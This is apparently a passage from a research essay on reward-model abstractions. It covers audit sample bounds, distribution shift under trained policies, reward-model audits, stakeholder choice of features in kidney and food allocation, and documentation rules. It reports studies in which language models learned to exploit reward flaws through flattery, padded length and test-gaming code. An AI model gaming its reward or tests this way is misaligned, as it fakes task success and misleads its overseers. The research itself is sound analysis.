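which is 5% when p is 0.00994. The 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful pairs is therefore about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of pairs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs. Finding one harmful pair among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and it would also show the auditor which distinction to restore.

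The calculation assumes that the owner always notices a harmful difference. If the owner notices only 80% of them, the bound rises to about 1.25%. The result also depends on who answers. If a different person judges each pair, and 5% of the pairs differ in a way that matters to one person in ten, only 0.5% of the answers will reveal a problem. An audit of 300 pairs would then have a 22% chance of revealing none. The bound limits how common harmful pairs are, not how much damage they do, so a ruined laptop counts the same as a scratched coaster.

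### When the policy seeks out rare states

The bound holds only for pairs drawn in the same way as the sample. If people steered the arm around laptops while the trips were being recorded, the mug might have passed over a laptop in only 2 of every 1,000 trips. Two random trips with the same description would then differ in this respect 0.4% of the time, and an audit of 300 pairs would have a 30% chance of including no such pair.

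The robot trains on the audited reward and moves to an office where half the desks have laptops. Its reward favours short routes, so it goes straight across. Half of its trips now pass over a laptop, and half of all random pairs are harmful. The audit was correct about the old trips, but the training and the move made harmful pairs 125 times as common.

If a new policy makes some kinds of pair up to M times as common, the bound on the harmful rate rises from 1% to M × 1%. At M = 100 the bound is 100%, so it rules nothing out. A policy that maximises the reward can make harmful states more common without targeting them, by favouring states that were rare in the sample, and nobody has checked how people value those.

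*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) measured such a shift in language models. As training went on, the share of responses that exploited a flaw in the reward rose to 26% for flattery, 40% for excessive length and 42% for code that games its tests. Among the highest-scoring code responses, 303 were exploits and two were genuine. A sample taken before training would have given little idea of these proportions.

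In these cases, the reward model's embedding clearly separated the exploits from the genuine responses, and the distinction was lost only in the final score. The scoring function is therefore the part to repair. An auditor who finds two responses with equal rewards should probe the embedding before concluding that the abstraction has merged them.

The developers can address the sampling problem by drawing the pairs from the trained robot's own trips. In the new office, almost any sample of 300 pairs would include many with a laptop under one mug and not the other. If the developers then repair the reward and retrain the robot, its trips change, so they need a new sample. They can also search for bad pairs, for example with metamers. A search can find rare cases much faster than random sampling, but if it finds nothing, it doesn't put a bound on how common bad pairs are.

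### Audits of real reward models

None of these methods appears in a published audit of a leading developer's own reward model. Most of them need access to the model's internals, and leading developers seldom release the reward models behind their chatbots. Linear probes have come closest, since Huo and colleagues used them to test open reward models. Value alignment verification has been tested in simulations and a small pilot, and metamers and McCallum's test come from other fields.

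Other audits of open reward models since 2025 have mostly looked for the opposite error, where a reward responds to differences that people don't care about. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of reward models and language-model judges with people's preferences, one quality at a time. The models disagreed with people more than half the time about vague answers and about jargon. *Reward Auditor* (2025) reworded responses without changing their core meaning and found that many models' preferences became significantly weaker. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and still found biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence. It also found new biases involving the style of particular models and the order of answers.

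*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's choice and checks them by editing the responses. It identified six suspicious patterns from 50 pairs of responses scored by RM-Mistral-7B, including a preference for polished or prestigious language.

An auditor could use the same editing method to look for lost distinctions, by changing something that people do care about and checking whether the reward falls. For example, the auditor could add the dangerous advice about potassium to an otherwise good medical answer. If the reward doesn't fall, a probe can show whether the embedding has lost the difference or the scoring function doesn't use it. Somebody has to think of the edit first, though, so this method is better at confirming a suspected omission than at discovering one.

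Outcomes can reveal omissions that nobody suspected. In *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), a reward model with a frozen image encoder scores imagined videos of what a robot might do. A second model learns from the results of carrying out the actions to predict when that score is too high. If the encoder misses a laptop and the robot ruins it, the damage could show up as a gap between the predicted and actual results. But the actual result is also a score based on chosen dimensions of quality, so the gap appears only if one of those dimensions covers damage to the laptop.

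## Who should choose the abstraction, and what should be recorded?

An audit can show that φ merges two states, but someone still has to decide whether the merge is acceptable. Engineers usually treat that as a technical decision. If it is partly a decision about values, technical skill alone doesn't qualify a person to make it.

### Meat or dairy

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that how people divide up possibilities is part of what they value. Her example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha sincerely rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy. But when she plans a meal, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she may eat something different than if she had asked "spicy or not?"

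Aronowitz argues against the view that a person's values are just their rewards. On that view, Masha's values are entirely secular, and her way of sorting food is an outdated habit of description. Aronowitz replies that people's categories contain information about what matters to them that nobody could work out from their current rewards. This information comes from identifiable sources such as past values, culture and language, so it isn't random. In one experiment she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely than the German speakers to press it when the direction of motion changed, which matches how French uses verbs. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and could become consistent by changing either her explicit values or her categories.

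The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. We can infer little about what people care about from how they divide a video into segments, and Aronowitz knows of no study that tests whether people's categories still reflect values they have abandoned.

A rival view is that a good abstraction follows from values already stated. The designer fixes the reward, then picks the abstraction whose best plan earns the most reward after subtracting a penalty for the computation it requires. A robot that trims a hedge maze needs to represent the height of the hedges, while one that just walks through the maze needs only a floor plan. On this view, the abstraction reflects the designer's values without adding any. Aronowitz accepts this for such robots but not for people, whose categories have other origins.

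Another objection comes from decision theory. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of an act doesn't depend on how the possibilities are divided up, because the value of a coarse possibility is the probability-weighted average of the values of the finer ones inside it. In the earlier example, crossing a desk is worth 0.45 on average whether the owner sorts desks by what lies on them, by their wood, or not at all. Leonard Savage's theory lacks this property. Aronowitz says her own argument doesn't apply to ideal agents.

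Neither objection helps an engineer who picks φ before learning the reward. Jeffrey's agent already has a value for a desk with a laptop on it and includes it in the average, whereas a reward learned over merged desks has only the average. Deriving φ from stated values has the same problem as bisimulation, because a reward learner doesn't have the values yet. So one can doubt Aronowitz's claim about human minds and still think the engineer is making a value judgement that nobody affected cares about the difference between the merged states.

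### Five candidates

Several kinds of people, and lately language models, could make this judgement:

| Who chooses | Knowledge | Cost | Legitimacy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | What the sensors and data can record | Low | Weak if other people bear the results | Their employer can answer for the choice |
| Individual users | Their own concerns | Time from every user | Strong for their own robot, weak for its effects on others | They live with the results but can rarely inspect φ |
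| Affected groups | Harms that engineers and users may not notice | High, because of recruitment and meetings | Strong if the worst affected take part | Spread over many people |
| Domain experts | Facts about the field | High per hour | Strong on facts, no special standing on values | Professional duties |
| Language models | Broad but second-hand | Very low | None of their own | Falls to whoever uses the model |

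In real applications, engineers and domain experts typically design the reward together, according to *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). Together they can handle the factual questions well, but the experts may not want to judge questions that aren't factual. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier study in which kidney specialists prioritized health and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers.

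*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives a more general reason to look beyond experts. People disagree about what matters, and there may not be a single right answer. This leaves what the paper calls a justificatory gap, which better engineering can't fill.

A sensible division of labour would let affected people say which differences matter, and let engineers and experts say which of those they can measure. Researchers have tried versions of this for food donations and organ transplants, though they usually made the final choice of features themselves.

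### Sharing out donated food

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food with organisations such as food pantries and has volunteers drive it there. The 23 participants were staff, donors, volunteers and people who worked for recipient organisations.

The researchers had already asked stakeholders what makes an allocation fair. They kept the most frequent answers that had reliable data, which gave eight features: travel time, the recipient's size, its clients' access to fresh food, the income and poverty rate of its neighbourhood, the time since its last donation, its recent donation total, and the type of food.

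Each participant chose between imaginary recipients in an initial 40 to 50 pairs, and a program fitted a weighted sum to their answers. Fifteen also wrote scoring rules by hand, and ten of them decided the fitted model represented their views better. For each donation, the models rank the possible recipients and the system combines the rankings by Borda count. Participants favoured unequal votes, on average suggesting 46% of the voting weight for the charity's staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors.

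Lee and colleagues ran the finished system on 1,760 past donations, and it spread them more evenly than the charity's dispatchers had. The Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same and 100 if one gets everything, was 42 instead of 68, and the median trip was 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. But choosing recipients at random gave an index of 32, and they did not compare the system with a rule that engineers had written alone. The gain may come more from having a consistent rule than from who wrote it.

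Participants had more influence on the weights than on the features. They could give a feature no weight, as one volunteer did with the recipient's size, but they worked from the same list of eight throughout. No feature directly measures how quickly a recipient can hand out food, though stakeholders had mentioned it. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might suggest the clients' race, gender or age and invite prejudice. An after-school programme and a shelter with the same eight values therefore get the same score. Someone who thinks children should come first would consider this merge harmful.

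A staff member mentioned a smaller detail that the computer would never have: people at one place love peaches and make pies with them. Most participants wanted a human dispatcher to make the final decision, partly because a dispatcher might know such things.

The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf.

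### Choosing who gets a kidney

In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, wanted the public's values to break ties when different sets of swaps allow the same number of transplants. They asked 100 people online to name four facts about patients that a policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. These were the most popular:

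| Fact about the patient | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health-related behaviour | 53 | 5 |
| Other health problems | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

The researchers kept the top three attributes and gave each two possible values: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people compared all 28 pairs of the eight possible profiles. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank was chosen 94.0% of the time. In simulations, the resulting weights made a large difference to patients whose combination of blood types is hard to match.

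Dependents were dropped at this stage, although over three times as many people wanted to count them as didn't. Two patients with the same profile therefore get equal weights even if only one has small children, and details of the software may decide who gets the kidney. Keeping dependents as a fourth two-valued attribute would have raised the number of pairs from 28 to 120, and a fifth attribute would raise it to 496. Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and say that real use would require experts, policymakers and patients.

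The open question may also have understated the concern. Freedman and colleagues note that people may not think of an attribute they would accept if asked directly, and that using age as an example probably raised its count. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public, asking an open question and then going through a prepared list. Twelve of the 20 (60%) gave reasons for counting dependents. The samples differ and one is small, so the contrast with 18% is only suggestive.

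The interviews also show that people who agree on a feature may still need it represented differently. Some people cared only whether a patient had any dependents, and others whether the dependents were young. Suppose someone values having any dependents at 1 and having none at 0. If the description contains the number of dependents, from 0 to 3, the best-fitting straight line gives values of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. The line ranks a patient with three dependents well above a patient with one, though this person sees no difference. A yes-or-no feature would fit this person exactly, but it would treat the two patients as the same even for people who think the number matters.

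Almost everyone ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation, but people disagreed about criminal records, lifestyle and obesity. Four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which put kidney choices to people ten times over two weeks, also found unstable answers. A feature list that the public has approved may therefore need review later.

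Asking a language model instead has its own risks. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) took 14 dilemmas that people had answered in an earlier study and gave each one to several models 60 times. The models mostly agreed with the majority of people about age and drinking but not about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents. People went against the majority in 17.3% of their answers, but the models did so in only 0.2% to 6.2%, so a developer who consulted a model would see less disagreement than exists. These models are now old, and training on a few human choices often brought their answers closer to people's.

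### Asking about outcomes instead

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) argues that comparing patients' attributes confuses means with ends. Many of Keswani and colleagues' participants, for example, used age as a stand-in for life expectancy after the transplant. If years of life are the real concern, describing patients by age treats two 70-year-olds with very different prospects as the same. In the paper, people therefore compare the outcomes of whole policies.

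Someone still has to choose the outcomes. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) warns that surgeons, patients, donor families and administrators often have conflicting aims, which can skew the preferences they report. They must choose, for example, whether to prioritise results after one year or after five. A list of future outcomes also can't represent the view, held by some of the interviewees, that past irresponsible behaviour should in itself count against a patient.

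*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers a procedure for people without technical training. The user works out the task's fundamental objectives and derives measurable outcomes from them. An algorithm then uses a diagram of causes and effects to select an easily measured set of outcomes that represents the others, and the user's comparisons determine the weights. With the mug robot, a user who starts from "don't damage anything" is more likely to think of the laptop than one who starts from a list of the arm's movements.

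In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), language models play both the stakeholder and the facilitator in this kind of conversation. They look for objectives people may have, work out which ones the observations can measure, and write code for those. If the observations don't include the laptop, the models could raise a concern about it but would have to drop it. A developer who saved the conversation would at least have a record of the omission.

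Few projects let people choose the whole description. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and found that most consulted people about particular settings without giving them power over key design decisions. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for sharing a budget among projects, goes further by having a committee of citizens debate and revise the criteria, then distribute points among those criteria. If "curiosity and interest" gets 19% of the points, it controls 19% of the part of the budget that follows the committee's criteria.

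### Reports that developers could write

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) say developers should discuss features with the people affected, including two dangers. A system is underfeaturized if it leaves out something people might want to argue about, as the mug robot leaves out the laptop. It is misfeaturized if it represents something in a way that rules out certain objections. A kidney rule that records only how much patients used to drink would be misfeaturized, because it couldn't take account of later treatment for addiction.

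Developers also have to protect privacy and keep the model trainable, so adding features isn't always the remedy. Dobbe and colleagues say that if people still object after discussion, developers should keep open the option of not building the system. Their framework is conceptual and doesn't prescribe a particular document.

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, do propose one. Developers write a Reward Report when they deploy a system and update it as they learn how the system behaves. These are the fields that bear most directly on φ, with entries that the mug robot's developers might write:

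| Field | What developers describe | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Environment details | States, observations and actions, and what stays outside the system | Mug angle and path length; no objects on the desk |
| Measurement details | How they measure each component and when the measurement is valid | Joint sensors, accurate to one degree |
| Reward details | How they built the reward and scaled its terms | Weights fitted to one owner's comparisons |
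| Oversight metrics | Measures outside the reward that someone should watch, and why they are outside | Spills; the robot has no sensor for them |
| Stakeholders | Whose interests the design includes or leaves out | The owner, but not colleagues at nearby desks |
| Limitations | Modelling choices forced by data, computing power or measurement | No camera, to save money |
| Offline evaluations | Test results, including behaviour under other definitions of the states | Routes after retraining with a laptop feature |
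| Update triggers | Events that reopen the report | A damaged object, or a move to another office |

The entry on oversight metrics would be especially helpful, because developers would have to explain why something they consider worth watching isn't in the reward. The comparison under offline evaluations could reveal a merge that nobody suspected, if a richer description changed the robot's behaviour.

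The form also suits chatbots. Gilbert and colleagues treat the text of a conversation as the state and the part that fits into the model's context window as the observation. Two long conversations that differ only in their opening lines may therefore give the chatbot the same observation, and a report could include this.

Gilbert and colleagues give example reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic-control project Flow. They worked with BlenderBot 3's designers on that report, and they invite contributions to a public collection. The examples show that the form can describe very different systems, but they are weaker evidence that companies would use it to write candidly about their own.

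### What European law requires

Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of the different parameters. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

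Annex XI has similar wording for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market have two more years to comply.

A state abstraction is a key design choice, so a careful provider would describe it. But neither annex specifically requires a list of rejected features or a test for harmful merges. The mug robot's maker could truthfully write that the robot optimises for steady and efficient movement. Providers keep this documentation for regulators and needn't publish it. Gilbert and colleagues criticised the draft Act and similar frameworks for favouring flexible interpretation over specific design decisions.

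### Whether a reader would notice the missing laptop

A reader of such documents would probably not discover a harmful merge. The best chance is with a feature list, if the reader happens to think of laptops. Even that doesn't help with an embedding, because "frozen image encoder with 21 million parameters" applies equally to an encoder that separates laptops from bare desks and one that merges them.

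The kidney and food studies are more open about their omissions than either annex requires. Readers of Freedman and colleagues' paper can see that 18 people proposed dependents as a feature and that the researchers dropped it, and they can object. Developers could likewise list the features they considered and rejected, with reasons, and name the groups who had no part in the choice. They could also report how many pairs of merged states people judged, which policy produced the pairs, who the judges were and what they objected to. For an encoder, a reader would learn far more from those judgements than from a description of the network.
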